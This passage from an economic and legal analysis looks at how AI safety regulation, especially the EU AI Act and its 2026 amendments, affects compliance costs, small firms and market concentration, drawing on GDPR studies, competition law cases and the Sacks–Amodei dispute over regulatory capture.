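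Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. Industry representatives told the researchers that €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. If all the staff cost twice as much, the total would be about 31 per cent of the development cost. The 17 per cent also excludes certification by an independent body, which Renda and colleagues estimate at another €23,000, or 13.5 per cent. Although they call the €29,277 an annual cost, they count it only once per system in their forecasts for the whole economy.

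The figure cannot be used to test whether compliance hurts small firms, because Renda and colleagues assume that the cost is proportional to the system's value. A €340,000 system counts as two average systems and costs twice as much to bring into compliance. Every company therefore pays the same percentage of its system's value, whatever the company's size. The same formula would put the compliance cost of a €100 million general-purpose model at €17 million, but the researchers did not examine any such model.

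### Where the €400,000 figure comes from

The €400,000 figure comes from interviews with one expert, Koen Cobbaert, who worked on health software at Philips. He described a company with 100 employees that wants to sell one medical device in the EU and has no quality management system (the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and changes its products). Six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey thought his figures were the most realistic.

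| First-year cost | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up and auditing company-wide systems | €180,000 | €292,550 |
| Documents and independent review for one product | €13,000 | €37,500 |
| Annual audit and a full-time compliance employee | €71,400 | €71,400 |
| Total | €264,400 | €401,450 |

Less than a tenth of the high estimate of €400,000 is specific to the product. The rest pays for systems the company can reuse, so a second product might add only €13,000 to €37,500. The €400,000 is therefore the cost of a company's first regulated product, and multiplying it by the number of AI systems the company sells would greatly overstate the total cost.

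A company that already has a quality management system would also pay less. Renda and colleagues estimate its one-off costs at €117,750 to €174,800, compared with €193,000 to €330,050 for a company starting from nothing. This gives an established device maker an advantage over a software start-up even if both have the same revenue.

### How later writers changed the figures

The figures became well known through the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation. In the center's 2021 press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller warned that a typical small or medium-sized company deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. But Renda and colleagues expected the developer of a certified, standard system to pay for compliance, and a company that buys the system to pay only indirectly, through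 the price.

The €31 billion matches the sum of the highest forecasts that Renda and colleagues made for 2021 to 2025. Those forecasts apply the 17 per cent to all AI investment in the EU, as if all of it were high-risk. If 10 per cent of AI is high-risk and companies already do some of the required work, the same tables give €2.4 billion, or about €4.4 billion with certification.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) makes both of these corrections. The original study itself gives the €400,000 total, although CEPS guessed that the Center had produced it by adding two separate figures.

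According to Tech Monitor, Mueller called the 10 per cent share arbitrary and argued that up to 35 per cent of the European economy was in sectors with high-risk uses. A Commission official replied that not all AI used in those sectors would be high-risk. A hospital's system for ordering bed linen, for example, is in the health sector but does not diagnose patients. Even at 35 per cent, the cost would be about €11 billion before any allowance for existing work.

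Academic papers have also confused the two figures. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the €400,000 and then restates it as 17 per cent of development costs, but it would be about 235 per cent of the development cost of the €170,000 system in the original study. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes the 17 per cent as a share of a system's "total expense", although Renda and colleagues compared the compliance cost only with the development cost.

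The €31 billion figure was still in use five years later, in the headline of an article calling for lighter rules, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). Bonefeld-Dahl directs DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies.

### The same bill for a small and a large company

Despite these problems, the €400,000 figure can show how a fixed compliance cost affects companies of different sizes. The second company in the table has the same revenue as the 150-employee firm that Pellegrino used to model compliance costs in *The AI Act*, an article for a small-business association.

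| Annual revenue | €400,000 as a share of revenue | As a share of profit, if profit is 10% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| €5 million | 8% | 80% |
| €23.2 million | 1.7% | 17% |
| €500 million | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| €5 billion | 0.008% | 0.08% |

The smallest company would lose most of a year's profit, while the largest would barely be affected. Large companies usually sell more products, but this adds little to their costs relative to revenue. If the €5 billion company had 40 high-risk products and each one after the first cost €37,500, it would pay about €1.9 million, or 0.04 per cent of its revenue. After the first year, the small company's costs would fall to the €71,400 for upkeep, which is still 1.4 per cent of its revenue.

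Renda and colleagues also estimated costs for smaller companies by assuming that half of most set-up costs do not depend on size. For a company with 50 employees, the high estimate falls only to about €319,000, or about €6,400 per employee, compared with €4,000 at the company with 100. Their formula gives about €25,000 per employee for a company with ten. They chose the even split for convenience and did not measure it, so the figure for the smallest companies is especially uncertain.

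The Commission official told Tech Monitor that a bill of €400,000 would be a "truly exceptional case", because most companies in these industries already have quality management systems. Mueller replied that this advantage would protect established companies and leave newcomers with the full cost. Renda and colleagues agree that the cost of a new quality system could deter entrants while having less effect on existing companies. They expected a moderate effect on the survival of small companies, since the rules cover only high-risk systems.

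Some companies told the researchers that they might avoid regulated AI altogether. Like the American companies that kept to hospital paperwork, they would be choosing a different market but might still use the same model.

Compliance also takes time, whatever the size of the company. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single technical standard, and counts about 35 standards planned for the AI Act. Not every company would need all of them. A large company can assign a different team to each standard it needs, while a start-up might have to delay its launch.

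### Double regulation and the Digital Omnibus

A product can be subject to both a sectoral safety standard and the AI Act. Suppose a factory robot has a camera system that stops its arm when a person comes near. Under the original AI Act, the manufacturer would have had to satisfy both machinery law and the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Much of the work would have overlapped, since both laws require the manufacturer to assess risks and document the design.

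Going through both procedures need not double the cost. Renda and colleagues estimated that certifying an AI system would cost €23,000 if done separately and €16,800 as part of a certification that the product already needed. Conflicting instructions may be the bigger danger, for example if two regulators disagree about which changes require a new assessment.

The EU tried to reduce this duplication with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), the high-risk requirements were also delayed because the technical standards would not have been ready in time.

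| High-risk AI | Original date | New date | Source of the AI requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | AI Act |
| AI in medical devices, toys or lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | AI Act, with a way to remove overlaps |
| AI in machinery | 2 August 2027 | Commission to add requirements by 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation |

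Machinery makers will still have to meet AI requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that works on occupational risks, notes that the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer should then face one law and one assessment.

Medical devices stay under the AI Act. The Commission can limit the Act's application where a sector's own law already has similar AI requirements, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's statement on the final vote. A maker of scan-reading software therefore has to wait to learn which of the Act's duties will no longer apply. It must also comply with the EU Medical Device Regulation, whose costs have already led some companies to withdraw products.

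The amendments also mean that fewer products count as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a feature that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically qualify if its failure would not endanger anyone. A drill that uses AI to save battery power could therefore avoid the high-risk requirements, unlike a camera that stops a robot from hitting someone.

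DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that the machinery change would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. This industry estimate is based on a report from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, and it is probably too high for most companies. It is almost twice what Renda and colleagues estimated for a company of 50 people building a quality system from nothing, and machinery makers often have such a system already. Companies would also save this amount only if the AI requirements disappeared, but most are due to return through machinery law. The same press release repeats the Center for Data Innovation's 2021 forecast that the AI Act would cut AI investment by nearly 20 per cent.

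The split between machinery and medical devices could eventually provide better evidence. Researchers could compare how many small companies enter the two industries before and after 2028, much as Rogers compared reclassified medical devices with similar ones. But if the Commission copies the AI Act's requirements closely into machinery law, researchers will learn little from the comparison because both industries will face almost the same rules.

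### Who pays when a general system becomes high-risk

The cost estimates assume that it is clear which company has to comply. For general-purpose AI, this often depends on Article 25 of the AI Act. Most duties fall on a system's "provider", normally the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. Article 25 moves those duties to another company if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
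- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

If a recruitment agency subscribes to a general chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants, the agency has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, so it becomes the provider of that system. The agency must manage the risks, write the technical documents and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The developer is no longer the provider of that system, but remains responsible for the ordinary chatbot.

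The developer must normally help the agency by supplying information and reasonable technical access. But Article 25 removes this duty if the developer has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave the agency with all the duties of a provider and much less help in meeting them. The agency may also have breached its contract with the developer.

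Despite the exclusion, a company that supplies a general-purpose model must give basic documentation, including the model's capabilities and limits, to businesses that build systems on it. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and assistance it needs. A start-up may have little power to negotiate such an agreement with a large AI company, but it can choose a different supplier if one offers better terms.

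The maker of the radiology report writer would usually be a provider from the start, because it builds a new product on a licensed model. It mainly needs to know whether the supplier's documents are good enough to use in its own assessment. If 20 specialists each spent €50,000 on tests that the supplier could have done once, they would spend €1 million in total. This resembles the case in Laufer and colleagues' game where only the specialist has to meet the safety requirement.

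Article 25 could therefore lead some specialists to use a smaller model that they can document themselves, which would support the claim that rules favour specialist systems. It could also lead others to pay more for a general-purpose model whose developer permits high-risk uses and provides the evidence. The second choice seems more likely for products that have to write or hold a conversation, since a small company would struggle to build a comparable model.

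Companies may also try to stay out of the high-risk category. Yew and colleagues suggest that a developer could add a person who approves the AI's advice and then argue that the system is not autonomous. They accept that there is little evidence of companies doing this so far. Adding a person might not make anyone safer, because people often accept an AI's advice without much thought. If the argument works, it will probably help companies that can afford good lawyers.

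### Websites chose larger suppliers after the GDPR

The GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU. It requires a legal basis, such as consent, for using the data, and fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its effect on market concentration is easiest to see among web technology vendors, the outside companies that websites use to place advertisements, measure traffic and provide other services.

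In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites before and after the GDPR took effect. A week after it did, websites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration rose by 17 per cent, equivalent to a market moving from 1,000 to 1,170 on the HHI scale.

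Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data, and from companies owned by Google and Facebook gaining relative share. Requests for visitors' consent did not explain it. The most likely reason is that websites can be held responsible for what their vendors do with visitors' data. A website that wants to reduce its legal risk can remove a little-known advertising company and keep Google, even if the smaller company has spent just as much on compliance.

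This concentrates the market in a different way from the one in the table of company revenues. The small vendor loses because its customers leave, and cutting its compliance costs would not bring them back. Banks may have the same effect if they find it easier to approve an AI model from their existing cloud supplier.

The overall changes in vendor numbers and concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018. They lasted longer among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Websites may have concluded that regulators were unlikely to punish them for using other kinds of vendor. If so, a strictly enforced safety standard could have longer-lasting effects than the GDPR did.

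Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. All vendors lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Websites outside the GDPR's legal reach also cut back on vendors, so comparing them with European sites would understate the law's effect.

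### Fewer apps, lower profits and more expensive data

The largest estimated effect on entry comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019, they estimate that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave. The number of new apps then fell by half.

The exits probably matter less than the fall in entry, because developers would mostly have abandoned apps that hardly anyone used. The fall in entry could do lasting harm because nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed. If one new app in 1,000 becomes popular and the number of launches falls from 100,000 to 50,000, users lose 50 popular apps. Janssen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, the GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

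These numbers are an imperfect measure of the GDPR's effect on companies. The GDPR affected the whole European market at once, so the study had no unaffected group of similar apps for comparison. Google also introduced new technical requirements for Android apps in the second half of 2018, which may have discouraged some developers. And the study counted apps, not companies, so a company that withdrew five of its six apps would appear as five exits even though it was still in business.

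*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compares companies with more and less exposure to the GDPR, based on their sales to the EU, across 61 countries and 34 industries. Exposed companies' profits fell by about 8 per cent and their sales by about 2 per cent. The fall in profits was almost twice as large among small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

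Profits fell much more than sales, so higher costs were probably the main cause of the fall in profits. Some of the lost sales might reflect customers moving to better-known companies. The results fit the competition claim fairly well, but lower profits do not show how many companies closed or whether markets became more concentrated.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) studied costs more directly in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, using seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. Relative to the American companies, the European ones reduced the data they stored by 26 per cent and their computing by 15 per cent. The researchers estimate that the GDPR would cause these reductions if it made data about 20 per cent more expensive.

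A 20 per cent rise in the cost of data raises a company's total costs by much less. If a company spends 5 per cent of its budget on data and keeps using the same amount, its total costs rise by 1 per cent. The burden therefore varies greatly between industries. The comparison with American companies may understate the effect, because those with European customers have to follow the GDPR too.

Demirer and colleagues find that data and computing are strong complements, meaning that companies need them together. When one became more expensive, companies used less of both instead of replacing data with more computing. Similarly, if a hospital needed both a general-purpose model and specialist software, a safety rule that made the model more expensive to verify would also reduce demand for the software.

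| Study | Main finding | Did the effect last? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg | 15% fewer vendors per website; concentration up 17% | Mostly gone by the end of 2018, except in advertising | Websites keeping large suppliers |
| Janssen and colleagues | A third of apps left; entry fell by half | Unknown after 2019 | Higher costs and less use of personal data |
| Chen, Frey and Presidente | Profits down 8%; sales down 2% | Unknown over the longer term | Mainly higher costs |
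| Demirer and colleagues | 26% less stored data; 15% less computing | Still present about two years later | More expensive data |

### How well privacy law can stand in for safety standards

The GDPR is a better guide to how buyers react than to what approval costs. A hospital that could be blamed for a supplier's unsafe software is in a similar position to a website that could be blamed for a vendor's use of data. But websites usually had no official certificate showing which vendors were safe. Medical device approval gives hospitals that assurance, so unknown companies may lose fewer customers than they did under the GDPR.

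The costs also arrive at different times. A new app developer can write a privacy policy, launch, and improve its compliance as it grows, but the maker of a diagnostic device often needs approval before launch. A strict safety standard could therefore deter more start-ups than the GDPR did, especially those with little money. On this point, Rogers's study of American medical devices is more relevant than evidence from the GDPR, even though contact lenses have less in common with AI than apps do.

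Privacy law is a poor test of whether sectoral safety standards favour specialist AI. Its main duties apply whether a company calls its chatbot a medical adviser or a writing assistant, so it can't avoid them with a disclaimer about intended use. Privacy law also doesn't require a company to prove that a system works safely for each task, which is where a specialist is supposed to have the advantage.

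In *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure*, Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2015) use a formal model to show that consent rules can benefit companies with a wide range of services at the expense of small and new ones. Someone who has already agreed to let one company use their data may prefer its new service to an unfamiliar specialist's, because using the specialist's would mean giving consent again.

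## What competition law can do about concentration caused by safety rules

After the GDPR took effect, many websites used fewer and larger suppliers, at least for a time. Competition law is supposed to protect customers from that kind of concentration, but it mainly governs what companies do, so it is much less useful when a legislature causes the concentration by imposing a cost on everyone.

### How concentrated are the two markets now?

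By most measures, the market for general-purpose models has become less concentrated since 2023. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent over the same period. The number of developers offering the best quality available at some price has risen from two to eight in three years, and they usually hold that position for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic" because it is so expensive to enter.

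The table compares models with some of the markets that supply their developers. The last column shows how many equal-sized companies would produce each index.

| Market | Date | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models on OpenRouter | July 2026 | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Paid access to language models | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Cloud computing | 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
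| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |

The figure for paid access comes from Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, and the others from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy*. The two figures for models differ partly because customers of OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to many companies' models, can switch very easily. Hospitals and banks often have contracts with one or two suppliers, so the OpenRouter figure probably understates concentration among their suppliers. The figure of 2,086 is high by the 1,800-point threshold that American authorities use now, although Du describes it as moderately concentrated, using an old threshold of 2,500. But it is less than half of Du's figure for early 2023, when OpenAI had 65 per cent of the market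 instead of 34 per cent.

Much of the new competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of use on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to Akimitsu. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed download records from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that concentration among open models began to fall sharply in early 2024. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, by Küsters and Kullas, concludes that competition between models is working for now, although other parts of the industry remain concentrated.

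Regulated industries may benefit less from these cheap models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that downloadable models are a poor fit for buyers who need an accountable supplier. A hospital, for example, wants a company that will take responsibility for a wrong diagnosis. A specialist developer could download a model, test it and take that responsibility for the finished product. It could also keep using the same version of the model for years, which is useful when every update requires new safety evidence.

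Much less is known about concentration in AI products for regulated sectors. GE HealthCare, the company with the most AI devices on the FDA's list, announced in July 2025 that it had 100 of them, or about 8 per cent of the total. Individual markets may be more concentrated than that share suggests, because a hospital that wants to detect bleeding in the brain cannot use software that reads mammograms. There may be only two or three suppliers for each job, and a count of authorisations does not measure sales. The market for driverless taxis is far more concentrated, with one large paid service in the United States at the end of 2025.

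### Three routes from safety rules to market power

Safety rules can drive small companies out of a market or keep them from entering it. They can make specialists depend on a general developer for safety evidence. They can also help a general developer compete with its own customers when it enters their sector.

The evidence is strongest for the loss of small companies, and comes mainly from the reclassified American devices and the European surveys of manufacturers. But those studies contain little about market shares, and exits do not always create much market power. In a market where five companies have 19 per cent each and five have 1 per cent each, the HHI is 1,810. If a safety rule drives out all five small companies and the others share their customers equally, the HHI rises to 2,000, and customers still have five large suppliers to choose from. The damage would be greater if one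 of the small companies had been about to grow.

There is less evidence of dependence on a general developer, but testing rules could cause it. Suppose the maker of the report writer pays $500,000 a year for its model, and replacing the model would require $3 million of new safety tests. If the product has five years of sales left, the supplier could raise its price by almost $600,000 a year before the maker would save money by switching to an equally good model at the old price. The more testing a regulator requires after a change of model, the more the supplier can charge. A long fixed-price contract would protect the specialist, if it had the bargaining power to get one.

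Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a formal model to show how this kind of dependence can also harm safety. A customer that cannot easily leave its supplier gains little from monitoring the supplier's system, so it monitors less. The supplier is then less likely to face a penalty, so it does less to prevent harm while still producing all the documents that buyers require. This result is theoretical. The available evidence, such as complaints from British financial firms that they knew too little about outside systems, shows that customers lack information but not that suppliers have used this to raise prices.

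General developers have begun to compete with specialists. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched health products in January 2026. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) argues that customer lock-in and the exclusion of rivals are most likely in markets for applications built on the models. Model suppliers can also have considerable power over the companies that build these applications. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company behind the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models.

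That dispute did not involve a safety rule, and there is little evidence that safety rules have caused general developers to enter regulated sectors. The new health products came with disclaimers meant to keep them outside medical device law. If OpenAI did seek approval for a medical product, it would have an advantage over its customers, because it already holds information about its model that they would have to request from it. The OECD also expects security concerns to favour companies that can sell a model and its protection together, which could happen without any new rule.

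### Why a costly rule does not break competition law

Competition authorities can usually act only against an agreement between companies, an abuse of market power or a harmful merger. If a start-up closes because it cannot afford a compulsory $3 million test, its largest rival gains customers without breaking the law.

In the United States, the rival will usually not be liable under antitrust law even if it lobbied for the test. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965, protects attempts to influence government even when the aim is to hurt competitors. In *Pennington*, a small coal company accused its larger rivals and the miners' union of persuading the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage for companies selling coal to a public power authority, at a level small companies could not afford. The Court held that such lobbying did not violate antitrust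 law. The doctrine does not protect a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit filed only to burden a competitor.

Companies have less protection when they manipulate a private body that writes safety standards. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low. An executive at Hydrolevel's leading rival also helped run a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which wrote the safety code for boilers. He helped draft a question to the committee, and the chairman's reply implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. The rival's salespeople used the reply to discourage customers from buying the device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the Society itself liable.

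*Allied Tube* (1988) went further. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes in its electrical code. The proposal to allow them failed by four votes. Many states and cities routinely made the code law, so the steel companies argued that they had only been lobbying. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result.

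These cases matter for AI because industry bodies write many of the technical standards that companies use to show compliance. If developers of general-purpose models packed a standards committee and got it to adopt a test that specialist models could not pass for reasons unrelated to safety, the specialist developers might have an antitrust case. Their case would be much weaker if the general-purpose developers had persuaded Congress to require the same test.

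Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard-setting agreement is normally lawful if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, companies remain free to ignore the standard, and access to it is on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. An agreement that companies use to shut out rivals is unlawful. But a start-up may not have an engineer to spare for committee meetings, and it may find that proving safety without the standard costs more than following it.

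European competition law can also apply to some abuses of a safety approval system. In 2012 the EU's highest court upheld a decision against AstraZeneca for withdrawing marketing authorisations for an older form of its ulcer drug Losec. Generic manufacturers needed those authorisations to stay in force so they could rely on the drug's existing safety data. A developer of general-purpose AI that withdrew a safety file simply to block a rival's medical product might face a similar claim.

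That claim would work only if the developer was dominant, which European authorities rarely find when a company has less than 40 per cent of a market. OpenAI's 34 per cent in Du's estimate would probably be too low, though a regulator could define a narrower market. American courts are even more reluctant to make companies help their rivals. A 2025 European ruling against Google makes it easier to demand access to a platform that a dominant company has opened to others. But the case was about the technical compatibility of an electric-car charging app with Android Auto, and it is unclear whether the same reasoning would cover safety evidence.

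### Mergers and market investigations

Merger review accounts for regulatory barriers more directly. Merging companies often argue that new competitors would appear if they raised prices. American authorities ask whether that entry would be timely, likely and large enough. Under its 2004 merger guidelines, the European Commission normally looked for entry within two years and treated regulation as a possible barrier. If scan-reading software takes three years to develop and approve, merging companies will struggle to make this argument.

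A merger between two makers of such software with 20 and 15 per cent of the market would add 600 points to the HHI (2 × 20 × 15), far above the 100 points that can make a merger suspect in a highly concentrated market. An authority could block that merger, but it could do nothing under merger law about a company that reached 35 per cent because its rivals had left the market.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a broader power to investigate a whole market and order changes without proving that any company broke the law. Several sector regulators share some of these powers but seldom use them. According to the CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026*, the CMA was the only authority to use its markets powers in the shared sectors during the year, including to investigate cloud services. A similar inquiry could examine whether testing rules tie specialists to their model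 suppliers, and could recommend changes to the rules.

Competition law can also hinder safety. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down together. A binding safety rule largely avoids this problem because each company obeys the government rather than making a deal with rivals.

### Do large companies ask for rules to exclude small ones?

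In the classic account of this suspicion, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Keeping out competitors may be worth millions to each established company, while the cost to each customer is too small to be worth a political fight. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and stricter where trucks competed more closely with railways. They were also looser where the roads were better, so they reflected concern about road damage as well as political pressure.

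David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and co-chair of the president's science and technology council, has made a similar charge against Anthropic since at least October 2025. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives a reason to take the concern seriously, whatever Anthropic's motives. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, but start-ups and open-source developers do not.

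The dispute resumed on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a possible law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower frontier development. Sacks replied that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models, and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

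Sacks's point about custom models is good if the law would cover them. At $2 million per assessment, a company with one general model would pay $2 million, and one with 50 specialist models would pay $100 million. Such a rule would push developers towards general models, whereas the shift claim predicts a move towards sector-specific ones.

Amodei had answered the charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). In a post reproduced by The Code/X Archive, he cites SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported, which he says completely exempts companies below $500 million. That slightly overstates the exemption, because some of the law's lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, also apply to smaller companies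 that train very large models. Still, a law with this kind of threshold would not affect most start-ups.

The threshold has to keep up with the technology. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as frontier AI. He predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. Legislators could meet this objection without abandoning the law by regularly updating the threshold.

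Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a kitchen inspection costs far less than a clinical trial. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) blame concentration on too little regulation of the search, cloud and data markets that AI depends on. They also criticise governments for relying on laws written for other industries, and that criticism applies to sector rules too.

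This dispute concerns rules for frontier developers, not sectoral safety standards. Amodei's proposals would not decide what evidence a hospital needs before it buys AI software to read scans. Some people who fear that frontier developers will capture their regulators prefer rules about how companies use AI. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that licensing model development would entrench a few companies and give a licensing board enormous power, but he supports regulating high-risk applications such as medicine. Sector regulators can be captured too, though established device makers or banks would probably capture them before AI companies did.

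### Remedies and their risks to safety

If competition law cannot remove the cost of a safety rule, legislators and regulators have to design the rule so that it harms competition less. They could, for example, make duties rise with a company's size. New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This protects start-ups, but a company earning $490 million might split itself in two to stay below the threshold. VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and modify.

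Revenue is an even worse guide to danger in a regulated sector. A company with ten employees could sell software that sets insulin doses, and its mistakes would be just as harmful as a large company's. Lowering small companies' costs is therefore safer than requiring less evidence from them. The FDA already charges small businesses a quarter of the normal fee to review a 510(k) application, but the fee is a tiny part of the total cost, so a subsidy for clinical testing would help more.

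Test results that companies can reuse would reduce costs wherever several products contain the same general-purpose model. But a result may no longer hold after a developer fine-tunes the model or changes its instructions, and one faulty test could let the same defect into every product that relies on it. Regulators should therefore still require tests of each finished product. No company wants to pay for a test that rivals can use for free, so the companies that reuse a result could pay a share of its cost.

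Reusable tests would help small companies that build on general-purpose models. But they would also make those models cheaper to verify, which would reduce the advantage that is supposed to push developers towards specialist models.

Shared test facilities help start-ups that lack the equipment, patient data or experts to run a good test. The EU has funded such facilities for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities since 2023. The main risk to safety is that developers see the same test cases repeatedly and train their systems to pass them, so a facility needs fresh cases that it keeps secret. It also needs independent managers, because a laboratory run by the largest companies in a sector could unfairly judge a newcomer's product unsafe, as the boiler committee did with Hydrolevel's.

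A regulatory sandbox usually lets a company try a product on a limited number of customers, under a regulator's supervision, before it meets every requirement. The OECD recommends sandboxes to encourage competition and experimentation. The best evidence comes from finance, where the economists Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues studied the British financial regulator's sandbox. They found that companies raised about 15 per cent more capital after joining, and that joining made them more likely to survive. These results suggest that a sandbox can help the companies that enter it, but do not show that customers were safe.

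The risk depends on which requirements the regulator relaxes. Letting 200 patients use a diabetes app while doctors check every dose is much less risky than suspending the rules for everyone. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* argues that an American bill would allow broad deregulation in the name of innovation. A good sandbox would limit the number of users, require the company to report injuries, and end on a fixed date. It should also be open to any qualified company, because a place in it would otherwise become another advantage for politically connected firms.

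Requiring general developers to supply safety information would be the most direct way to address specialists' dependence on them. Article 25 of the EU AI Act includes such a requirement, but developers can avoid much of it by prohibiting high-risk uses. The FDA has proposed only a voluntary system. A stronger rule could require any developer that sells its model for medical use to give the regulator a confidential file on the model's training, known failures and updates. Confidentiality matters because a public list of a model's weaknesses would help people misuse it.

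Documents alone may not be enough. In a worked example by Burnat and Davidson, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the supplier does nothing. When customers find it hard to switch and there are no independent audits, the supplier reduces the chance only to 37 per cent. Easier switching lowers it to 27 per cent, and adding strong audit rights lowers it to zero. Their formulas imply that the audits would achieve this even if switching remained difficult. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a regulator should not count on competition between suppliers to make AI safe. Easier switching would still be valuable because it limits what suppliers can charge.

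A strict duty to supply information could also reduce competition. A developer that gives away an open-weight model earns nothing from a hospital's use of it and may refuse to prepare a safety file. If the law barred specialists from using the model without that file, they would have to buy from the few large companies that supply both. Regulators could avoid this by letting the specialist or an independent laboratory test the downloaded model to produce the missing evidence. Testing would not reveal everything about how the developer trained the model, so a regulator might reasonably still refuse it for the most dangerous uses.
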